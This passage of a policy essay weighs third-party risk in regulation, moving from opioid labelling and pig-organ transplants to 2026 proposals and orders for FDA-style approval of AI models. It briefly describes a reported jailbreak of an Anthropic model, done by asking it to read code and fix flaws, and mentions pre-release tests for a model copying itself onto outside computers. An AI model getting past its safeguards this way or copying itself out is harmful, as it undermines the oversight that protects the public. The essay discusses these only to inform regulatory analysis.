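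| New cases within 12 months | Long-acting opioids | Long-term opioid therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Abuse | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Addiction, standard criteria | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Addiction, adjusted for pain | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The adjusted figures are lower because the researchers counted most symptoms of addiction only if the patient gave a reason for them other than pain. Under the standard criteria, a patient who keeps taking opioids because the pain is unbearable can look much like one who is addicted. The patients with the greatest need may therefore appear to be harmed the most.

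The second study used the records of about 220,000 patients who began long-term opioid treatment between 2006 and 2016. Within five years, about 1.5% of patients in the three private insurance and managed care groups had an overdose, compared with 4.1% in a group covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. About 17% of first overdoses were fatal. Multiplying these figures gives 2 to 7 deaths per 1,000 patients over five years, but this estimate is rough because the 17% comes from a longer period.

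Even the overdose figures are uncertain. Some patients may have overdosed on illegal heroin or fentanyl after they stopped taking prescribed opioids, and the researchers could not reliably separate suicides from accidents. They also missed overdoses that a bystander reversed without medical help. About 80% of patients dropped out of the records before the study ended, perhaps often because they changed insurers, and those who left may have had a different risk from those who stayed.

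Both studies measured harm to patients, so they cannot show how many children, relatives or buyers of diverted tablets are harmed by opioid prescriptions. They also did not measure the benefit of long-term treatment. The FDA has allowed long-term use because pain can be severe and other drugs can fail, but it still lacks good evidence that opioids keep working. A separate randomised trial will compare the benefits and risks of long-term use.

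*FDA Requiring Stronger Safety Labels for Opioid Medications* quotes then FDA commissioner Marty Makary, who called the change "long-overdue" and said that approval and postmarket monitoring also needed modernising. In its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen agreed that the changes were overdue but argued that they were insufficient. It also said that manufacturers had not fully carried them out by January 2026.

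### Objections from both sides

Public Citizen had already called the 2019 draft "woefully inadequate", mainly because the FDA listed topics it would consider but did not tell companies which studies to run. The agency's 2015 guidance on abuse-deterrent opioids had included 14 pages of detailed recommendations, including how to design trials. The FDA had also encouraged companies to compare new drugs with existing ones in a 2014 draft on painkillers, but it withdrew that draft the day before it announced the 2019 one.

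In the draft, the FDA answers the question of comparisons partly on legal grounds, saying that its approval powers do not let it require new drugs to be superior to existing ones. At the 2019 hearing, it asked whether it needed new powers to do so. Citeline's *Opioid Approval Standards Could Change Under New US FDA Plan* reported that the agency later considered requiring new opioids to be safer than existing ones. But Public Citizen had asked the FDA only to recommend comparative trials, as the agency had been willing to do in 2014, and the legal limit does not explain why it dropped that recommendation.

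Public Citizen also objected that the draft never uses the word "diversion". This is a weaker criticism, since the group accepts that diversion is a form of misuse and abuse, which the draft does cover. More importantly, the FDA sets no level of harm to others at which it would refuse to approve an opioid. This lets the agency judge each drug on its facts, but companies cannot predict its decisions, and critics cannot easily show that it has broken its own rule. More detail would help, although even detailed guidance would not be legally binding.

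In April 2019 Public Citizen asked the FDA to stop approving new opioids until it adopted the Academies' framework. Raeford Brown, who chaired the FDA's advisory committee on painkillers, joined the petition, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioids*. *Opioids* described the petition as unlikely to succeed because the agency was already changing its approach.

People who treat severe pain worry about the opposite mistake, that doctors will apply general limits on opioids to patients those limits were never meant for (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026, *Cancer Pain Care Requires More Than an Opioid Prescription*). The 2022 opioid guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) excludes cancer pain and end-of-life care. The FDA warns that stopping opioids abruptly or cutting doses quickly has led to serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide. Limits that protect people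 other than the patient can therefore lead to patients' deaths if doctors apply them carelessly.

The FDA tries to deal with this by using the label to reserve long-acting opioids for severe pain and tell doctors not to withdraw them suddenly. The American Medical Association also emphasised tailoring decisions to the patient in *New FDA opioid labeling keep focus on individualized care*. Public Citizen's moratorium would have left existing opioids available, many of them cheap generics, so most patients would have kept their current drugs. It would mainly have hurt patients who might have done better on a new drug.

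Restricting prescriptions may not protect other people. The Academies warned that people who lose access to prescription opioids may turn to heroin, and advised the FDA to consider this before acting. Parker (2026), in *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of “Fentanyl Free America”*, reports that synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, now account for an estimated 85% to 90% of US opioid deaths. Total opioid overdose deaths fell by about half between June 2023 and January 2026. A regulator who controls only prescription drugs has limited influence over these deaths, and could increase them by pushing patients towards illegal suppliers.

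### What carries over to AI

The opioid case shows that a regulator can count harm to third parties within an ordinary benefit-risk assessment. An AI regulator could do the same for common harms such as fraud. It could collect reports from banks and police, compare each new model with those already available, and restrict a model that made these harms worse. Congress could also require the regulator to consider third parties, as it has for tobacco. CSPI notes that the FDA must consider public health when it regulates tobacco products, and so weighs the benefit of e-cigarettes to adult smokers against the risk that young people become addicted.

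The FDA has extensive data on opioids because so many people have already died. According to CSPI, nearly 500,000 Americans died from opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2019. Regulators have no such record for a disaster that has not yet happened, and a few years without one provide little evidence about the risk. If a certain kind of disaster happens at random, once a year on average, there is still a 5% chance of three years passing without one, so three such years cannot rule out even a rate that high.

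The FDA assesses some dangers before a drug goes on sale, such as whether a tablet's colour might attract children. It can do so with some confidence because it has seen what happened with similar products. AI developers can also test whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but without past cases, nobody knows how reliably the results predict an attack. The tests can show that one model is more dangerous than another, but the actual risk to outsiders remains very uncertain.

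Comparing each product with its predecessors also works less well for AI. If a new model can do something dangerous that no existing model can, there is no earlier product to set the acceptable level of harm. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a regulator might approve a long series of them whose total risk it would have refused at the start.

Opana ER caused infections one at a time, so withdrawing it could still prevent later ones. But a single catastrophe caused by an AI model could do most of its damage before anyone could withdraw the model. To prevent that kind of harm, a regulator would have to restrict access before any cases had occurred, and some people with serious needs would lose a useful tool because of an estimate that might be wrong.

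## Animal organ transplants and the risk of starting an epidemic

US regulators faced this problem in the 1990s with xenotransplantation, the transplant of living cells, tissues or organs from animals into people. A pig kidney or heart may save a patient who would otherwise die waiting for a human one, but it might also introduce a new virus into the population. The probability is small, and nobody has been able to measure it. Regulators can use hospital records to study the harm from opioids, but they had to write rules for xenotransplantation with no data from past outbreaks.

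Delaying animal organ transplants also put patients at risk. According to the Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001), 13 patients were dying each day in the United States for lack of a transplant.

### How a pig organ could start an epidemic

Breeders can rid pigs of many viruses by selecting uninfected animals, weaning piglets early, or using vaccines and drugs. These methods don't work against porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs). A retrovirus inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, and PERVs have become part of the pig genome. Every pig inherits them, in up to 60 copies, according to *Neutralizing Antibodies Against the Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses (PERVs)*.

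Skin and distance protect a farmer who handles pigs. A transplant removes both protections, and the patient also takes drugs that weaken the immune system to keep it from rejecting the organ. FDA's *Source Animal, Product, Preclinical, and Clinical Issues Concerning the Use of Xenotransplantation* (2003), a guidance document for companies, describes three ways this could lead to disease: a microbe that is harmless in pigs could make people ill, a microbe that healthy people fight off could thrive in a patient with weak defences, or a pig virus could combine with a human virus to form a new one.

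To start an epidemic, the virus would then have to spread. It might adapt to human cells inside the patient and pass to a partner or carer through body fluids. A latent virus, which can stay in the body for years without causing symptoms, would be especially dangerous because people could pass it on before any doctor noticed. Hepatitis C can take about 30 years to cause illness, according to a Federal Register (2016) notice. The FDA gives the example of HIV, which had spread widely before anyone recognised it.

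Laboratory work makes the early steps plausible. By 2001, researchers had shown that two types of PERV can infect human cells in a dish. Human blood serum can destroy the virus, but the Public Health Service noted that PERV becomes resistant after a single passage through human cells. Scientists also suspected that some measures to prevent rejection, such as removing the patient's antibodies to pig tissue, might affect how easily the virus infects the patient. If these measures make infection easier, they increase the danger to other people even as they help the patient.

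In a more recent experiment, PERV infected human cells within 24 hours of contact. Shirini, Ladowski and colleagues (2026), in *Xenotransplantation Literature Update*, caution that the cells were heavily exposed in a laboratory and that the result does not show that the virus causes disease in patients.

Patients can accept the risk to their own health, as they do with natalizumab, but they cannot accept it on behalf of a spouse, a nurse or a stranger on a train, who have no way to avoid a virus that nobody has detected. The virus could also spread to countries where no one can get a pig kidney.

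### Which patients the rules allow

The Public Health Service, which includes the FDA and the CDC, published a draft guideline in 1996 and received more than 140 comments. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons called the guideline an unnecessary intrusion into surgery, while a group of 44 virologists wanted strict regulation. Participants at a 1997 government workshop broadly agreed that nobody could say how likely an animal virus was to infect a recipient. They still considered small, well-controlled trials appropriate, partly because the trials would help scientists understand the risk. Some participants at a second workshop in 1998 wanted a moratorium until a national advisory committee was set up.

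On 16 October 1997 the FDA halted every trial that used pig tissue because of the laboratory findings on PERVs. To resume, companies had to develop tests for PERVs in the tissue and in recipients, and tell patients in the consent form that these viruses can infect human cells.

The FDA was stricter about organs from monkeys and apes, whose viruses many commenters thought were more likely to infect people. It put its guidance on these transplants into effect without waiting for public comment. The guidance asked companies not to propose such trials, even for dying patients, until scientists knew more about the risks.

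For other animals, the 2003 guidance tells companies to enrol only patients who have a "serious or life-threatening" disease and no other treatment that is safe and effective enough. Companies may enrol other patients only if they can show a "very high assurance of safety". Patients should also stand to gain a clinically significant improvement and a better quality of life, and companies should consider whether patients can comply with long-term monitoring. The FDA (2016) reissued the guidance under the same title and kept this rule.

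The FDA limits animal organ transplants to seriously ill patients. This resembles the ordinary drug rule, but the agency gives a different reason for it. With natalizumab, a patient's serious disease justified a risk to that patient. The FDA says it limits transplants "because of the potentially serious public health risks". It accepts that severe disease and a lack of alternatives can improve the balance of benefit and risk for an individual, but it also tells companies to assess the danger to the public.

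### Safeguards around each transplant

Pigs should come only from closed herds, which accept new animals only if they are at least as healthy as the existing ones. Companies give the FDA a list of the viruses, bacteria and parasites they screen for. The FDA also considers housing, feeding and veterinary care, since good husbandry may keep out infections that no test can yet detect.

Doctors monitor the recipient for life, even if the organ fails or the trial ends. Hospitals store samples of plasma and tissue, and the Public Health Service recommends a system that links these samples to the recipient's medical records and the pig's records for 50 years. If an unfamiliar illness appeared decades later, investigators could test the samples for its cause.

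The 2001 guideline asks the company running the trial to offer counselling on infection to family members and other close contacts, before the patient consents and afterwards for as long as they need it. The 1996 draft had advised recipients not to donate blood or organs. FDA advisers later recommended that blood banks turn away recipients and their close contacts, but in 2001 the agency was still deciding which contacts this should cover.

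These rules depend heavily on recipients' cooperation. Participants in an ordinary trial can leave whenever they like, but a transplant recipient who stops attending check-ups may endanger other people. Hurst, Padilla and colleagues (2024) write in *Close contacts of xenograft recipients* that nobody has a workable way to enforce lifelong monitoring.

### Whether relatives and partners must agree

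Hurst and colleagues ask what doctors owe to the people most likely to catch an infection from a recipient: carers, members of the household and sexual partners. These people might have to undergo tests or quarantine, and some of them, such as a recipient's children, cannot simply keep their distance. The paper compares five options:

| Option | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A | Only the recipient consents and accepts monitoring |
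| B | The recipient also lists close contacts, who learn about the risks and receive a form that they need not sign |
| C | Close contacts give formal consent and a blood sample, with more tests if the recipient shows signs of infection |
| D | Contacts of contacts are included too, and the recipient keeps the list up to date forever |
| E | The recipient stays in hospital until the risk has fallen substantially |

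Hurst and colleagues choose B. They reject A, which is roughly current practice, because it leaves contacts without the information they need to decide how to behave around the recipient. Under C, taking blood would make each contact a research subject, and a patient might lose the chance of a transplant because a relative refused. Option D has no clear stopping point, since every contact has contacts of their own. They think a short stay in hospital may be sensible, but they reject E as a long-term measure because an infection could stay hidden for months or years.

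Option B is practical, but it informs contacts without giving them a veto. Someone who objects to the transplant can move out or end the relationship, and neither is much of a choice for a dependent spouse. The recipient also lists contacts before the operation, so the list would miss a partner met five years later. People outside the household get no say, even though an epidemic would mostly affect them.

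Someone else could protect these people's interests. The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argues that the ethics boards that approve research should have an explicit duty to protect bystanders. Daniel Wikler replies that the boards exist to protect research subjects, and that less burdensome solutions should come first. Another proposal is for research funders to set up special committees to review the risk to bystanders. Hurst and colleagues see a conflict of interest when the funder is a company that profits if the trial goes ahead, and would rather put the committee in a university hospital or a government agency.

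### What has happened to recipients

The first recent transplants took place under expanded access, which lets a seriously ill patient receive an unapproved product outside a trial. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a pig heart to a 57-year-old man with terminal heart failure. He could not receive a human heart or a long-term mechanical pump, and had spent 48 days on a machine that did the work of his heart and lungs.

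Screening had found no porcine cytomegalovirus in the pig. Doctors detected the virus in the patient's blood 20 days after the transplant, according to *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation*, and he died on day 60. The virus contributed to his death, but it seems to have stayed in the pig tissue, and later experiments found that it does not infect human cells. The screening therefore missed a known virus that breeders know how to eliminate, though it probably could not have spread to other people.

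Pig kidneys followed in 2024. Eisenson, Seizilles de Mazancourt and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation*, and the hospital group Mass General Brigham describe these early outcomes:

| Kidney recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts General Hospital, March 2024 | Patient died after 52 days, of heart problems that the hospital considers unrelated to the transplant |
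| NYU Langone, patient with a heart pump | Kidney failed on day 47, probably because of an antibody attack |
| NYU Langone, 53-year-old woman | Kidney removed on day 130, after doctors reduced her immunosuppressants because of severe infections |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, Tim Andrews | Pig kidney served as a bridge to a human one |

Eisenson and colleagues also mention an animal kidney that worked for about nine months. By February 2026, only a handful of living people in the United States had received an animal kidney, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Two Kidney Xenotransplant Recipients Share What It Was Like to Make History* (2026).

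Formal trials have begun. In November 2025 United Therapeutics announced that NYU Langone Health had carried out the first transplant in the EXPAND trial of pig kidneys. The trial starts with six patients and can grow to 50 if an interim review is favourable. Participants are 55 to 70 years old and have been on dialysis for at least six months. They are either medically ineligible for a human kidney or more likely to die or remain without a transplant than to receive one within five years. Researchers assess the main results after 24 weeks, then follow participants for life and screen them for animal infections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pig kidney transplant trial begins at NYU Langone*.

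The FDA has cleared a second company, eGenesis, to run a trial in 33 patients on the waiting list. The trial should start in early 2027, according to Renal Interventions' *“Encouraging” early data shared from first kidney xenotransplant patients*.

Researchers have found no PERV transmission in animal studies or in early human recipients, and Eisenson and colleagues conclude that infection is not currently the main obstacle. They also describe no infections in recipients' contacts, but they report no results from testing those contacts. This is encouraging, but very few people have received these organs. If each transplant had a 26% chance of infecting the recipient, there would still be a 5% chance of no infections among ten people. Most of the organs lasted only months, and a latent virus might take decades to cause illness.

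Outsiders may also learn less from now on. Shirini and colleagues note that, because of regulatory standards, hospitals disclose much less about patients in formal trials than they did about the early cases. There are good reasons to keep trial patients' information confidential, but people outside the trial bear part of this risk and have an interest in hearing promptly about any infection.

### Whether grave need can justify a risk to the public

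Most people accept some risk from strangers. Motorists endanger pedestrians without their consent, yet few people would ban driving. Anyone might need a kidney one day, so people who bear a little of the risk also gain a little from having the treatment available. Eisenson and colleagues describe a survey of 5,008 Americans in which more than half said they would take a pig organ rather than keep waiting, if it worked as well as a human one. But respondents were imagining themselves as patients, and fewer might agree to share a house with a recipient. The argument that anyone might benefit also doesn't apply to people in countries without the treatment.

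On the opposite view, kidney failure gives a patient a reason to risk their own life but gives strangers no reason to accept any risk. This view explains why consent matters so much in the natalizumab case. Taken strictly, though, it would also rule out driving, which puts strangers at risk too. Its defenders need to say that some risks are too small to require justification, and nobody can show that the risk from a pig organ is that small.

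A rough calculation suggests that severity matters less here than the drug rule implies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a transplant gives a patient 5 more years of life and that an epidemic would kill a million people who each lose 30 years. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the transplant has less than a 1 in 6 million chance of starting the epidemic. The limit is 1 in 3 million for a patient who gains 10 years and 1 in 60 million for one who gains 6 months. The acceptable risk therefore varies by a factor of 20 across these patients, while estimates of the actual risk could easily differ by a factor of thousands. An expert would reject all three transplants if they put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and accept all three if they put it at 1 in a billion.

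The case for trials is stronger than this suggests, because what doctors learn could help thousands of later patients. That was part of the reasoning in 1997. But a trial makes the public safer only if doctors detect an infection while they can still contain it, which is least likely with a latent virus.

The US rules allow a patient's need to justify a risk to the public, within limits. A transplant normally requires grave need, but the company must also reduce the risk, and the FDA can stop every trial at once, as it did in 1997, however ill the patients are. The exception for products with a very high assurance of safety follows the same logic, since a patient's disease can be less serious if the danger to others is small.

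A more modest argument for reserving pig organs for the very ill is that if each transplant adds some danger to the public, doctors should do few of them and choose the patients who gain most. This argument doesn't assume that sick people are entitled to endanger others, but it does require the number of transplants to stay low, and companies are preparing for growth. United Therapeutics opened a production site in Houston in October 2026, its third such facility, before the FDA had approved its organs (Adkison, 2026, *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs*).

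The patients are also changing. The 2022 heart recipient was close to death, while people in the kidney trials can stay alive on dialysis, at least for a time. Leonardo Riella, a kidney specialist at Massachusetts General, told Fortune (2025) that even a year off dialysis would be a huge advantage. Kidney failure is serious, and many of these patients will never get a human organ. But their need is less immediate, and too little time has passed to rule out a slow infection.

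Grave need is also a weak reason to accept a risk that a company could remove. Scientists can now use gene editing to inactivate PERVs throughout the pig genome, according to *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation*, and the March 2024 kidney came from a pig with 69 edits. The ten edits in United Therapeutics' pigs deal with rejection, blood clotting, inflammation and organ growth, and leave the PERVs in place. The FDA has allowed transplants from both kinds of pig. That may be reasonable, since no recipient is known to have caught PERV, but it means the agency does not require the lowest public risk technically possible.

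### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could start with a few users who have a serious need and no good alternative, and expand only after a safety review, as EXPAND does. It could also record which version of a model each user had and what they did with it, so that investigators could trace a harm discovered years later. These records would intrude on privacy, as lifelong medical monitoring does.

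The 1997 halt may be the most useful precedent. The FDA acted on laboratory evidence without waiting for an outbreak, and told companies what they had to do before trials could resume. A developer could likewise suspend access when a test reveals a dangerous ability in its model, and say in advance what evidence it would need before restoring access.

Selecting AI users by need is harder than selecting transplant patients. Doctors can confirm kidney failure with a blood test, and nobody fakes it to cause harm, but someone planning a cyberattack has good reason to pose as a security researcher. A transplanted kidney also has only one use, while a user who obtains a general-purpose model for a grave need can also use it for other purposes unless the developer blocks them.

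General-purpose AI also has no equivalent of a close contact. A transplant recipient can list the people at home, but an AI-assisted attack could harm anyone, so a developer that wanted the agreement of everyone at risk would face the endless list of Option D from the outset. Public bodies would have to represent those people. Hurst and colleagues' objection to company-run committees also applies, because a developer that decides alone whether its users' needs outweigh the danger to everyone else also profits from the release.

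## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

A regulator, rather than the developer, could decide whether an AI model is released, as the FDA does for drugs. Researchers, politicians and AI executives have suggested this for years, usually calling it an "FDA for AI".

Drug approval combines a ban on unapproved drugs with an assessment of each drug's benefits and risks. A government could copy only the ban and hold every AI model to one safety standard, regardless of the model's potential benefits. Most "FDA for AI" proposals effectively do this, so they do not allow for severity-scaled risk tolerance.

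### Early proposals

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests. The ones he described were all for dangers, such as the model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that a simple version of approval regulation would suit the most advanced models. The product is hard to define because other companies modify models and build on them. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, some of which could spread from person to person or from computer to computer. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, but think governments should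 first learn from lighter regulation and better tests.

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, comes much closer to adopting the FDA's weighing of benefits against harms. The institute points out that the FDA judges safety and effectiveness together, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm. Any AI system may do some harm, so a regulator has to decide whether the benefits are larger, which requires evidence of those benefits. The institute would therefore make developers explain which problem a system addresses and what good it does. It warns against measuring that good mainly by profit or growth.

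Drug-style approval would make a developer prove a model's benefits before they could count in its favour, as a drug company must. But the institute thinks the method works best for a particular application, such as a program that reads X-rays. It doubts that anyone can list the possible harms of the underlying general model in advance, and suggests that financial regulation, which considers failures that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide. It also distinguishes the users of an AI system, such as employers, from the people the system is used on, such as job applicants. An employer's need for faster hiring is a poor basis for deciding how much risk applicants should bear.

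*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval scheme, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The scheme would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power and would start before the model exists:

1. The developer applies for permission to train the model, and gives a timeline, an estimate of how capable the model will become, and proof of its security measures.
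2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The argument for copying the FAA is its safety record. US commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But aviation engineers know what belongs on the list from decades of crash investigations. *Certified Safe* names the lack of an equivalent list for AI, and of reliable experiments for each item, among the scheme's main difficulties.

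An aircraft also has to meet its list of requirements whatever it will carry, even if it will sometimes fly transplant organs to patients. A regulator who followed this scheme would hold a model for cancer research to the same requirements as one for writing advertisements, unless the requirements took each model's uses into account.

### Why "proven safe" is not the FDA's standard

The White House took up the idea in 2026, after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which new models would go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

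The FDA does not require companies to prove that a drug is safe in the everyday sense. For example, it allowed natalizumab back on sale even though it expected more deaths. It also requires evidence that a drug works, which Hassett did not mention.

*Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse the drug. Companies did not have to show that their drugs worked until 1962, when Congress also extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days.

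If an AI developer only has to prove safety, it never has to show that the model helps anyone, so the regulator has no benefit to weigh against the risk. Taken literally, "proven safe" is also a standard that no capable model could meet. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a model whose safeguards nobody can get around. In practice, the phrase would have to mean that the remaining risk is below some level. In his brief remark, Hassett did not specify that level or suggest that it might depend on what people need the model for.

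### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

The administration planned to sign an order in May but dropped the plan over fears that it would slow American companies in their competition with China. President Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

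Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to help decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". The order says it authorises no mandatory licensing or permits.

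So, unlike the FDA, the order neither requires approval before release nor weighs benefits against risks. Its threshold determines which models the government may review, but the order does not say how much risk is acceptable for those models. Need matters only in the rules on access. The government and the developer choose partners to receive a model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and agencies are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools. A hospital's need can get it access sooner, but does not change how much risk other people have to accept.

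Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

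Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

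Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the danger sound small. But the action against it compares badly with the FDA's halt to pig-tissue trials in 1997, when the agency told companies what they had to do before they could resume. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the action rested on no formal test and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

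The order also restricted access by nationality rather than by need. Under its terms, a foreign engineer at a hospital lost access, while an American who wanted help with a party game could have kept it. In the end both lost access, as did the security staff who, by Anthropic's account, use such abilities every day to protect computer systems. Nationality may be a rough indicator of the threat a user poses, but it doesn't indicate how much the user stands to gain.

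The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. Natalizumab, by contrast, returned only for patients who had no better options left.

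### From a voluntary review to a licence in practice

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 case settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion from the political right.

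Adam Conner made the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product is unlikely to treat a government request as optional. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August and declined to publish it. Conner worries that an administration could use secret rules to reward allies, for instance by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. He still thinks a president may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant that power with mandatory disclosure and court review.

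The framework was still secret in October. That month, in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Officials may also weigh a model's benefits informally, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. By contrast, the FDA publishes its reasons for approving a new drug, and patients and companies can dispute them.

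The legal basis is weak too. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security in June that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit system without authority from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog concluded that the action against Anthropic stretched export-control law. A licensing law might also face limits, because if courts treat a model's output as protected speech, the government would probably have to justify each refusal, whereas drug law requires the company to show that its product should be approved.

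On 6 October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI in a podcast interview (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Hinton noted that before a company can sell a drug, it has to convince the FDA, which takes work costing about a billion dollars. He thinks AI should face at least that much, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became far worse.

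In the same interview, Hinton said that AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education for people to reject it, as another Chinese outlet, 虎嗅网, reported in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). In his proposal, these benefits are a reason to keep developing AI in general, but they don't count towards approving a particular model. Like Hassett, he would have companies show that a model is safe, without asking how much good it does.

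### Objections to an FDA for AI

Two days after Hassett's remark, the law professor Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against the comparison. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) draws on the work of his colleague Bronwyn Howell, who distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A drug has a fixed chemical structure, so its dangers are limited and measurable, but a language model responds to an almost endless variety of requests and fails in some ways that nobody has thought of. Lyons doubts that a government could certify the absence of failures that developers can't predict, and he fears that its certificate would give people a false sense of security.

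Lyons overstates the contrast with drugs. Natalizumab had a fixed structure, but nobody could measure its risk of brain infection when the FDA first approved it. His main example, the false statements that chatbots make, also weakens his argument, because researchers already count these errors on sets of questions. His argument is much more convincing for catastrophes, where there are no cases to count.

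In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights agrees that the FDA is an imperfect model, since an AI system's behavior depends on later training, its users and the software it connects to. But she thinks hacking is an exception, because whether a security flaw exists and whether a model exploits it are yes-or-no questions. She would make the government's review compulsory for hacking, where tests are most reliable, and leave aside for now dangers that are harder to test, such as biological weapons.

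Rosenblat's point holds for a model's abilities, but a regulator weighing benefit against risk would also need to know how many attackers will use the model, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. The tests she describes are better suited to a rule that refuses or restricts any model above a certain level of ability.

Lyons also objects that large developers can afford a long approval process more easily than new ones, which may be why some large developers ask for it. The AI Now Institute, although sympathetic to the FDA, agrees that the agency's rules have reduced competition between drug companies. *Certified Safe* would limit the problem by regulating only the largest models, which already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, so a start-up with a small model would be exempt. But computing power is an imperfect sign of danger, so the exemption could miss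 a small model that is good at hacking, or the rules could burden a large one that isn't.

Lyons would rely on lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations rather than on approval. He notes that no law made Anthropic hold back Mythos. Rosenblat replies that a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer, or one that changes its mind. Lawsuits are also limited, because a court acts after the harm, has to establish that the model caused it, and can't collect more than the company owns. If the worst outcomes are as unpredictable as Lyons says, compensation is least likely to work for those outcomes.

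The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, objects that any administration will eventually use a regulatory choke point to gain power. It prefers the existing arrangement, in which developers have voluntarily let a government centre test new models since 2024. The events of June make the objection hard to dismiss. They also count against severity scaling in particular, because an official who can approve a risky model for its large benefits has more room for favouritism than one who must apply a published limit.

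### A fixed ceiling on risk

Under a fixed ceiling, a regulator would set the maximum risk a model may impose on other people and refuse every model above it, however useful. In the earlier inequality, this would be a limit on E, the harm to others, that does not rise with the benefit B.

The two rules can disagree in both directions. In this invented example, the ceiling is 10 days of healthy life lost by other people for each user:

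| Net benefit per user (days) | Harm to others per user (days) | Weighing alone | Ceiling alone | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60 | 8 | Release | Release | Release |
| 5 | 8 | Refuse | Release | Refuse |

People usually want a ceiling because of cases like the first row, where users gain more than others lose but the others never agreed to the exchange. A ceiling is not enough by itself, because it would admit the model in the third row, which does more harm than good. Using both rules keeps that model out, but it also rejects the first model, which would have produced a net gain of 20 days per user.

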